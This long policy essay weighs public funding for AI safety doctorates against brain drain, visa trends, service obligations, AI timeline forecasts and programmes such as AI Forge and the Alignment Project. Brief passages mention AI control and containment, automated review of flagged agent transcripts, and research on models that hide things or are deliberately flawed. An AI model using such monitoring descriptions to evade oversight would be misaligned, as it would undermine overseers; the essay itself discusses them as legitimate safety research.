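Suppose the government pays $570,000 for a doctorate and the graduate joins a frontier AI company, which paid for none of the training. One view is that taxpayers have subsidized some of the richest firms in the world. Most people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States do so at public universities, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), so the public has often paid twice, through the grant and through the university.

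Some academics worry more about who ends up with the knowledge than about the money. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, and expertise concentrating in what they call the "Silicon Tower". People there use models months ahead of anything the public can buy. The median OpenAI researcher has AI agents that do 3.1 days' worth of work for every day of human labour. Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the AI labs build.

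Companies also choose research topics differently. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* praises scientific institutions for dividing power among committees that allocate resources, boards that set priorities and reviewers who judge the results. When a researcher moves to a company, their managers hold much of that power.

The opposite view is that safety research has to happen where people build the models, so a graduate who joins a company is doing what the grant was for. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that many kinds of safety research benefit massively from close access to frontier models and the systems that run them. Its examples include testing whether a company's safeguards would stop a particular threat, and building flawed models on purpose to try out safety techniques. The facts in the Lawfare essay also support this view. If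 a researcher inside OpenAI has better models and gets several times as much done, a safety researcher who stays at a university gives up a great deal.

Which view fits a given graduate depends mainly on the work the company assigns, which the surveys don't record. They count someone who tests models for deception the same as someone who improves advertising. Most AI PhDs who join companies must be working on something other than safety. In 2023 and 2024, 566 of them took company jobs, while the 2025 headcount found 85 safety researchers of any age at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be less than half of those 566.

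People who wrote their theses on AI safety are presumably much more likely to do safety work at a company than AI PhDs in general, which is a reason to fund doctorates in AI safety rather than in AI as a whole. But funding these doctorates doesn't help a government that wants independent researchers, because a safety researcher at a company can't publish without the company's agreement.

A simpler answer to the complaint about subsidy is to fund the doctorates with a tax on AI companies. The firms that hire the graduates would then bear the cost of training them, and nobody would have to restrict where they work. The tax would not prevent the loss of knowledge that worries Chandar and Frazier.

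### Movement between countries

Graduates can also leave the country that paid for their training. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in machine learning, for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They found that 41 per cent work in China and 34 per cent in the United States. In 2022 the United States led China by 46 per cent to 27.

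Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports from the same data that only 34 per cent of the roughly 3,500 authors working in the United States had trained there, while 97 per cent of the roughly 4,100 working in China had trained in China.

Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, so someone with a bachelor's degree from Peking University and a doctorate from Berkeley counts as trained in China. Many of the other 66 per cent probably took their doctorates in the United States, some of them on federal grants, so American training may contribute more to American AI than these figures suggest. The data are more informative about who paid for the early stages of training. About 2,300 of these researchers took their first degrees abroad, so other countries' families and taxpayers covered most of their education, and the United States could gain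 an elite researcher by paying for only the last few years.

Publicly funded training is a bargain only if the researchers stay, and so far most have. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on 100 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019 who had Chinese first degrees and were then working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, including 41 in companies and 40 as professors. The sample is small, and losing a few researchers can matter more than the totals suggest. Ten had gone to work for Chinese institutions, including Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI. American start-ups now use Moonshot's models in place of American ones.

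The greater risk for the United States is that such students stop coming, and larger grants can't help those without visas. The share of Chinese-trained researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute the rise to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules.

Europe keeps 60 per cent of the researchers who took their first degrees there, and India keeps 10 per cent. A British or German government that pays for doctorates in AI safety should expect some of the graduates to end up in California. It would lose less than it would in most fields, because it could use their published methods for testing dangerous models just as well at home. It would lose more if it wanted to hire the graduates for its own agencies.

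Ma and Yang could trace only authors with structured online profiles, and their sample has too many academics and too few people from companies. They say this bias affects the trend for Europe but not the trends for the United States and China. But companies that keep their best work secret send less of it to conferences, so the American share of elite researchers may be higher than 34 per cent.

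### The service obligation

A government can try to influence where graduates work by attaching job requirements to their funding. The main American example is the CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which has funded cybersecurity students since the early 2000s in return for a period of government work. In 2026 NSF renamed it CyberAICorps and extended it to AI, including the security of AI systems, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*.

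A graduate student on the scholarship gets tuition, a stipend of $37,000 a year and $6,000 for expenses such as conferences and equipment. Undergraduates get a stipend of $27,000 and the same allowance. Scholars must be citizens or permanent residents, do summer internships, and then work on AI or cybersecurity for a government organisation for at least as long as they held the scholarship. Scholars on the AI track take a formal AI programme with at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity.

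The scheme is a better fit for people who will defend government systems than for people who will do research. Doctoral students can apply, but the support lasts at most three years, and NSF expects every scholar to finish their degree within the three years of the university's award. The median computing doctorate takes 5.7 years, so most doctoral students could join only about halfway through.

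Universities can also claim up to $12,000 a year per student for staff and other costs. If tuition is $20,000, a figure chosen for illustration, a graduate student costs $75,000 a year, and the maximum award of $2.5 million supports about 11 of them for three years. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* lists the 14 universities that received the first awards under the new name in July 2026. At 11 students each, they would train about 150 people, far more than the nine new AI PhDs who took government jobs in 2024, though many of the 150 would have a master's or bachelor's degree rather than a PhD.

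The penalties for not serving are severe. Scholars must start a qualifying job within 18 months of entering the service phase and complete their service within five years, according to the federal regulations on CustomsMobile. Those who don't must repay the scholarship or have it converted to a student loan, which accrues interest from the date of the original award under NSF's rules. For example, a scholar who received $50,000 at the start of each of three years, with a loan at 7 per cent simple interest, would owe about $187,000 if they still had no government job 18 months after graduating.

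For two decades, few people had to worry about this. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that Mark Montgomery, who worked on the legislation behind the programme, estimates it has had between 4,000 and 5,000 participants, or up to 200 a year. Some of those who spoke to CyberScoop had not considered government work before they applied and mainly wanted someone to pay for their education. The obligation to work in government changed the careers of at least these participants, an effect that can't be shown for most grants.

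### When the government stopped hiring

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal workforce by about a tenth. That year 116,912 people joined the government, 55.6 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to the Pew figures in *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent*. The scholars still had to find government jobs, even though the government was hiring far fewer people.

Agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services began withdrawing job offers in February 2025, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). The organisers cancelled the January job fair where scholars normally meet employers, and an official email advised them to "get creative". Jobs with government contractors didn't count towards the scholars' service requirement, and they competed for the few eligible posts. About 250 of them began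 to organise. One, who already owed more than $100,000 from an undergraduate degree and could owe another $150,000, no longer wanted to work for the government.

The damage may outlast the hiring freeze, because professors choose whom to recommend for the scholarship. A former White House official told Nextgov/FCW, in a report carried by Route Fifty, that professors may hesitate to nominate students if the scholarship is likely to turn out badly for them.

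Nobody had had to repay by November 2025, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, promised a "mass deferment" of the deadlines for finding jobs once that autumn's government shutdown ended. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, also promised 100 paid internships for the summer of 2026, but cancelled them in April after Congress failed to fund its parent department, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That month, CyberScoop reported that the backlog of graduates without jobs was growing and that the deferment was still to come.

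Hiring has since picked up in places. OPM opened cybersecurity posts in its new Tech Force to CyberCorps scholars, among others, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. These posts last two years, so a scholar with three years of service to complete would need another job afterwards. In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least 33 per cent of outside recruits be early in their careers, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*. The number of early-career recruits this would mean depends on how many people agencies hire. A third of the 2025 intake would be about 39,000 people, and a third of the 2024 intake about 87,000.

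The government also has plenty of applicants. When the Pentagon advertised a cyber apprenticeship in the summer of 2026, it closed applications early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Another scholarship adds one more applicant, who will owe a large debt if nobody makes an offer. Two of the students Nextgov/FCW interviewed attended the University of Central Florida and the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Both universities are on NSF's list of new awards, so they will be recruiting more scholars before anyone has shown that there are jobs for them.

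### Posts first, then scholarships

Some participants told CyberScoop that the government should offer a scholarship only if it has a job for the student to fill. The Pentagon's SMART scholarship, which covers science and engineering more broadly, comes close to this. Applicants choose military laboratories and other facilities that match their interests, and scholars take civilian posts in the department after graduating. The program made more than 650 awards in 2026 and has placed over 6,000 people, according to *SMART Scholarship Program Marks 20 Years*. A budget cut can still eliminate a promised post, but a laboratory that has picked a particular student has a reason to fight for the position that an agency lacks for a CyberCorps graduate it has never met. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also urges the government to reduce the uncertainty over hiring for CyberCorps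 scholars.

The same rule would limit a service obligation for AI safety researchers. Kraprayoon's proposed pilot might pay for 9 to 18 doctorates. If all the graduates owed service and finished in the same year, the government would have to at least double its 2024 intake of new AI PhDs to employ them. It could easily afford to, but it would have to create the posts and keep them funded for the roughly six years until the students are ready.

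An obligation is also least effective at keeping the people an agency most wants. If an agency offers $120,000 and an AI company offers $300,000, the $187,000 debt in the earlier example is roughly one year's difference in pay before tax, and the company could cover it with a signing bonus. Graduates without such offers can't afford to repay the debt, so they stay in government jobs while the most sought-after leave. A larger penalty would keep more of the best graduates but also deter more of them from applying.

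CyberAICorps scholars must complete their service at a government organisation, so they could not do it at METR, a nonprofit that can't fill its posts. If the aim is to have more researchers outside AI companies, a better rule would accept any research job at a university, nonprofit or public agency. Graduates would then have other kinds of employer when one stopped hiring, and the government would not need to create every post itself.

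## Whether training takes too long now that AI does research

Even if a government creates research posts and keeps them funded, it has to wait for people to fill them. Suppose NSF published a new call for AI safety proposals in February 2027. If it followed the schedule of its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, professors would have until May to apply. Review would take some months, so the first money might arrive that autumn. American universities mostly admit doctoral students once a year, so professors would choose theirs over the winter, to start in September 2028. A student who took the median 5.7 years would graduate around May 2034, and a faster one might finish in 2033.

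A professor can save time by moving an enrolled student onto the grant. A student who began in 2025 would be entering their third year when the money arrived and would finish in 2031. This wouldn't increase the university's number of doctoral students, but AI safety would gain a researcher three years sooner. Britain's shorter doctorates also save time. UKRI held its competition for new centres in 2023, and York's first students are due to finish in 2028.

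### What the forecasts are about

Whether 2034 is too late depends on when AI will be able to do the graduates' work. Forecasters' dates differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are forecasting different things.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates for AI that can replace human AI researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect it to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They count AI as able to replace human researchers if a company would rather use AI alone for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

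Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for it is 2040, and that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion in AI progress that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50 per cent. They differ mainly over whether AI can greatly speed up its own development without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks it likely that better AI will get more research out of the same computers, which will lead to still better AI, so that years of progress take months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it a high probability.

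Patel's own view is in between. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May. They forecast a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

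| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| AI experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. On the same assumption, they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20 per cent by then. But AI could take over safety research long before it outperforms every lawyer and accountant, so 2050 is not a forecast of how long safety researchers will have work.

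The panel may also have been too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the poll closed.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. Its April 2025 scenario was built around 2027, but that December Kokotajlo pushed the date back to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the group settled on 2027 for automated research. Although these milestones differ, a student who applied for a doctorate last winter would have seen the group's forecast move about three years earlier before the end of their first term.

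### How much research AI already does

The main reason for the November change was an investigation by METR, which spent August to October inside Anthropic. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. AI was mostly helping researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

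Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. That is a good reason to expect automation sooner than they forecast in August, but also a reason not to trust their new dates too much. Outsiders also can't check the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

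Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

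Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Anthropic sells Claude and acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. But a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large to be mostly a measurement problem.

There is less evidence about safety research in particular. The best example is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

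Anthropic measured how much of the gap each group closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, with about $18,000 of computing. That is less than a fifth of the yearly cost of a doctoral student under the assumptions used earlier.

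But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Much safety research has no such score. For example, a student studying whether a model is hiding something has to decide what would count as evidence before running any experiment.

Mint also reports that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was about 12 per cent for AI-driven research and development, so the agents were doing safety work too. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic considers computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Models may also differ in how well they do safety research. thezvi's *AI #194* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra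 underperforms on it.

### The objection from timing

People who finish their training after AI has taken over the research can't help with it. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, believes that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference, and urges listeners to apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas. Rodriguez cites a calculation by Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving that if changing fields takes three months and only a year is left, a newcomer has nine useful months and loses over a tenth of them by waiting a month. On that timeline, a doctoral student who starts in September 2028 would begin too late to contribute.

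Zabel therefore favours safety research that can pay off quickly, along with work to influence AI companies and fast-moving policy. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, so Rodriguez and Zabel are not independent sources. Still, the timing is a problem even if their dates are uncertain. If AI has a one-in-three chance of taking over safety research by 2031, a new doctoral programme has the same chance of producing no graduates in time.

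Students will also judge for themselves whether long training is worthwhile. A government that offers a student a five-year place in 2028 can't assume the student will view a research career the same way in 2030. Some students may leave early, and good candidates may ask for more money or not apply. AI safety could also gain researchers, because people who lose confidence in another research career may be willing to switch, and many of them already have the training needed for short fellowships.

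### What students can do before they graduate

A doctoral student who starts in September 2028 could publish a first paper in 2029 or 2030, four or five years before finishing. That would be barely soon enough to matter if Patel's forecast is right.

AI now does well at the small, well-defined tasks that new students usually start with, such as reproducing an earlier result. Anthropic reports that AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the original code and data, rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. A professor can now get such a task done without a student, and a student who hands it to an AI agent may not learn what the task was meant to teach.

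Students may instead move on to harder questions sooner, while agents run the experiments. Experience still seems to help people use AI well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. However, the sessions date from October 2025 to April 2026, when Claude was leading a much smaller part of Anthropic's own research than it does now.

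Governments could also fund routes into AI safety that are shorter than a doctorate. A twelve-week fellowship fits within even the shortest forecast if it starts on time. Postdocs take longer to recruit but already know how to do research, so a grant awarded in autumn 2027 could have them working on AI safety early in 2028. Both routes still rely on doctoral programmes for recruits.

### If progress is slower

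Doctorates are worth most if the short forecasts turn out to be wrong, which could happen if the supply of chips or electricity limits progress or if AI remains poor at choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but does not rule it out. thezvi takes the chance of upheaval in 2027 seriously, but thinks that people have changed their forecasts too much since METR's report and should also be ready for a fairly normal 2029.

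In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that people who bet on being replaced by AI can lose a great deal. He expects AI to amplify what skilled people can do, which would make this the best time to build skills. People who spent the next few years trying to get rich before their skills became worthless would miss that opportunity. A government that stopped training researchers in 2027 would be making a similar bet, and reversing it would take most of a decade.

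People could also decide to slow AI progress. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves. A slowdown is therefore far from certain. If one did happen, its main purpose would be to let safety research catch up, so demand for safety researchers would rise just as they had more time to work. A one-year pause would do little for a student who starts in 2028, but one lasting five years or more could make the programme worthwhile.

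### People to check and direct the AI

Supporters can also argue that automated research will still need people. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Research results need checking too. In the weak-supervisor experiment, the problem looked nearly solved on the agents' own score, and only a further test showed that the method did not carry over cleanly to the models people actually use.

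This argument would hold even if AI reached the AI Futures Project's milestone. That milestone concerns what a company would prefer, and a company might accept AI checking AI when a regulator or the public would not. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make such an AI pursue what people want. If they are right, the AI's research into its own safety would especially need checking.

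It is much less clear how many people the checking would employ. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week. After further automated review, about 50 a week went to a person, according to Mint. If each took an hour to read, one or two people could read them all. Deciding whether a research result is sound takes far longer than spotting an agent that breaks a rule, but on these figures the checking seems to need a few very good reviewers more than a large new generation of them.

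The reviewers would also have to be ready when AI takes over research, not six years later. If the shortest forecasts are right, they would have to be people who already know how to do research. Paying them to stay in universities or public agencies would then help more than funding new doctorates, which would help only if the checking continued into the late 2030s.

### How the best mix depends on the forecast

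A hypothetical example shows how a forecast of when AI will take over safety research changes which training a government should fund. Suppose $570,000 pays for one doctorate, two postdocs or ten short fellowships. The government wants as many extra years of safety research as possible before AI takes it over, and a year of a trained researcher's work counts the same whenever it happens.

- Ten fellows train in summer 2027, and each starts useful work three months earlier than they would have otherwise. Together they add 2.5 years.
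- Two postdocs from other fields start in January 2028, work on AI safety for two years each and then go back. Together they add four years.
- One doctoral student starts in September 2028, contributes nothing in the first year, counts as half a researcher until May 2034 and as a full one after that. Without the grant, the student would have worked on something else.

| AI takes over at the end of | Ten fellowships | Two postdocs | One doctorate |
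|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2040 | 2.5 | 4 | 9 |

Someone with a slow forecast might give these dates probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 per cent, which makes a doctorate worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.8 years. The fast, middle and slow forecasts below loosely follow the AI Futures Project, Patel and Erdil, but the probabilities are made up.

The last column shows the best way to spend $2.28 million, enough for four purchases. It assumes that a second purchase of the same kind adds only half as much as the first, because the best applicants and supervisors are already taken.

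| Forecast (2027 / 2031 / 2040) | Ten fellowships | Two postdocs | One doctorate | Best use of $2.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (60 / 30 / 10%) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 20 fellowships, 2 postdocs, 1 doctorate |
| Middle (30 / 50 / 20%) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 10 fellowships, 4 postdocs, 1 doctorate |
| Slow (20 / 30 / 50%) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 10 fellowships, 2 postdocs, 2 doctorates |

The right balance between fellowships and doctorates depends on the forecast. Even under the fast forecast, some doctorates are worth funding once the best fellows have places, because a one-in-ten chance of nine years' work is still valuable.

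But the doctorate could easily lose its lead under the slow forecast. If half the students would have gone into AI safety without the grant, a doctorate is worth 2.4 years, less than two postdocs. If one postdoc in eight stayed in AI safety instead of returning to their old field, postdocs would roughly match doctorates. A government that expects slow progress should therefore care as much about keeping the people it attracts from other fields as about funding new students.

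Under the fast forecast, the fellowships' lead depends on how soon they start. If a government could not run them until 2028, they would be worth 1 year instead of 2.5, and nothing else it could buy would be worth much more. It could save time by paying an existing programme such as MATS to take more fellows, but private donors can already do that. If donors have bought the first ten fellowships in the example, the next ten add only 1.25 years. A government that accepts the slow forecast would then do best to spend its $2.28 million on four postdocs and two doctorates, and buy no fellowships.

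## Current government programmes as ways of training people

The most relevant new American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026. It funds university research projects of up to a year but doesn't fund doctorates or postdocs directly, and professors decide how much of the money to spend on students. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project, and AI companies provide some of the money. Both are primarily research programmes, so their value as training depends on whom the professors hire, how long the funding lasts and what the students can access.

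### AI Forge

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House asked DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. AI control covers ways to make a system do what its operators intend and to contain it if it doesn't. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack. The programme therefore supports AI security research as well as safety and transparency research.

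*AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants to the programme, argues that military and intelligence work needs things that commercial AI does not provide. A system may have to meet strict certification standards, connect securely to old infrastructure or act faster than a person can supervise. These problems lack "immediate commercial payoff", so companies leave them underfunded.

That is plausible for the military problems. One example in the guide is an agent that works across several levels of classification and must not leak secrets between them. Few ordinary customers need such an agent. The argument is weaker for the three fields as a whole. Delaney and colleagues found that companies already publish a good deal on interpretability, and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research's work on control generously. Eight frontier AI companies also attended the workshop that settled the list of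 problems, so they evidently care about the answers, even if they would rather not pay for all of the research.

DARPA hopes early public research will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest afterwards, which would be crowding in. On its website, DARPA also tells the companies that they will be able to use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". Taxpayers could reasonably ask why some of the richest companies in the world need government help to use that talent.

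AI Forge is a poor fit for anyone who wants public money to train critics of the industry, because the companies belong to the forum that will fund and guide the projects, alongside universities and government agencies. A student may well learn a great deal from this contact and get a job through it. Still, projects should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which matters for independence because other researchers can then check and reuse them. This works against the shift from papers to patents that Babina and colleagues found.

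### The money and the first awards

DARPA's official request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project for up to one year, with several awards a year. The first round had a lower cap of $1.5 million, including overhead, for 12 months of work, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform.

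In October 2026 the Pentagon gave a figure of $40 million for AI Forge, in an announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, but did not say how many years it covers. Kraprayoon's fellowship would cost the same amount every year. AI Forge's $40 million would pay for about 27 projects at $1.5 million each, if none of it went on running the programme.

The money does not seem to have reached any students yet. The first round of applications had closed by late August, when GovSignals listed no active projects. In late November, 16 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' front page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, set out topics for a second round but still showed no awards. Coefficient Giving can approve a large grant within weeks, but it doesn't first need two agencies, eight companies and the intelligence services to agree on a research agenda.

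Universities are interested. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, including Dakota State, Howard and the University of Texas at El Paso as well as MIT and Berkeley. That is far more than the fifteen or so university groups in the 2025 headcount, although signing up does not make a university good at AI safety research.

### Whether a one-year project can support a doctorate

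The assumptions used for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were that half the money goes on students and that each student costs $100,000 a year. On the same assumptions, a one-year, $1.5 million project would support seven or eight students. The whole $40 million would pay for 200 student-years, enough for about 35 doctorates, although no student could complete a doctorate on a single award.

American students already rely on a series of short grants, so the one-year length of AI Forge funding is less of an obstacle to training them than it sounds. Students in the NCSES payroll data received an average of 27.1 months of research funding from 3.4 grants. That is about eight months per grant if the grants did not overlap, which is shorter than a year on AI Forge.

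Twelve-month awards make it difficult to bring new people in. A professor who admits a student commits to five or six years of support, and a 12-month award covers only the first. If the professor relied entirely on one-year awards and had an 80 per cent chance of winning each new one, which would be remarkably good, the chance of winning the next five in a row would be about one in three. A sensible professor would admit the student only if other money were likely to follow, and would otherwise put an existing student or a postdoc on the project.

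AI Forge will probably redirect people already in universities more than it increases the number of doctoral students. That could still help if AI soon takes over much of the research, because enrolled students will finish years before new ones.

Short projects also give professors good reason to choose experienced postdocs over first-year students. The winning teams have to demonstrate their results at the end of the 12 months, and a first-year student may spend half that time learning the tools. If professors spent a quarter of the money on students instead of half, the $40 million would pay for only 100 student-years.

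Some of the rules are good for trainees. The lead professor must spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on the project, or about a day a week, which should leave some time for supervision. The main budget can cover student stipends and tuition. Applicants request cloud computing and credits for AI models separately, so a professor doesn't have to choose between paying a student and paying for the experiments. DARPA also promises access to frontier-scale models, though not necessarily unreleased ones.

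Citizenship is a bigger constraint. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Students and postdocs from abroad can join in other roles, but they must submit extra forms and get approval before taking part in the pitch for funding. Professors who are short of time may find it easier to leave them out, even though international students earn most new US doctorates in computing.

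The agencies plan to revise the research agenda every six months. It has already gone from 15 challenges in three areas to nine topics in four areas, one of which is new and covers how to verify AI systems' results and justify continued trust in them. Regular revision makes the programme less likely to become outdated than the King's and Imperial doctoral centre. But a student who took 5.7 years to finish would see about 11 revisions, and a thesis question needs to stay worth answering for longer than six months.

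### A five-year alternative

The Pentagon also funds university research through a much older programme, the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). It will give 20 teams a total of $150 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. The average award is $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. This annual amount equals the cap in AI Forge's first round, but MURI funding lasts five times as long, provided that the research goes well and Congress keeps funding it.

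One of these teams combines machine learning with logical rules to make AI more reliable and transparent. The University of Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million of the team's $7.5 million, according to *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026). If half of Maryland's share went to students, it would fund seven student-years, about as many as one AI Forge project. At Maryland, though, one student could start at the beginning of the project and stay for almost an entire doctorate, leaving two years of funding for another student.

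If DARPA spent its $40 million in the same way, it could fund five teams instead of 27. It would then have to guess which five groups and subjects would still be worth funding in 2031, which its six-monthly revisions are meant to avoid. A compromise would be to keep the one-year projects and promise two or three more years of stipend to any new student a professor admits for them. At $100,000 per student per year, three extra years for 50 students would cost $15 million.

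### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to applications in July 2025, with £15 million. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as people intend. By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million and its first 60 projects had been announced. The projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

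The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. Some of the unsuccessful applications must have been weak, since the Institute invited people who were just beginning to explore the subject. Even so, a few hundred research groups were willing to work on alignment if someone paid them.

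The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. The rules don't set how much of that should go on students. If half did, the fund would pay for 83 four-year doctorates at York's cost of £40,600 a year. It would pay for only about 32 at American costs, using the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The true number is probably lower still, because some of the money goes to organisations that don't award doctorates, such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

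The fund may do more to increase the supply of supervisors. Two of its grantees, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and will now apply this work to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. Professors like these already have students, reputations and departments. If a grant of £450,000 leads one of them to work on alignment for several years, it may bring in students who would never have applied to an AI safety programme.

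Such a newcomer may know less about alignment than the students do. The Institute partly addresses this by providing expert advice. According to the call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "Research Sponsor". Successful applicants can then discuss their ideas with an expert from the Institute's alignment team throughout the project. One experienced researcher who advises six professors could indirectly improve the training of a dozen or more students. Because the field is short of trusted supervisors, this advice may be worth as much as the money. The fund also offers computing and model credits. The Institute, a British public employer with more than 100 technical staff, might also hire some of the people trained.

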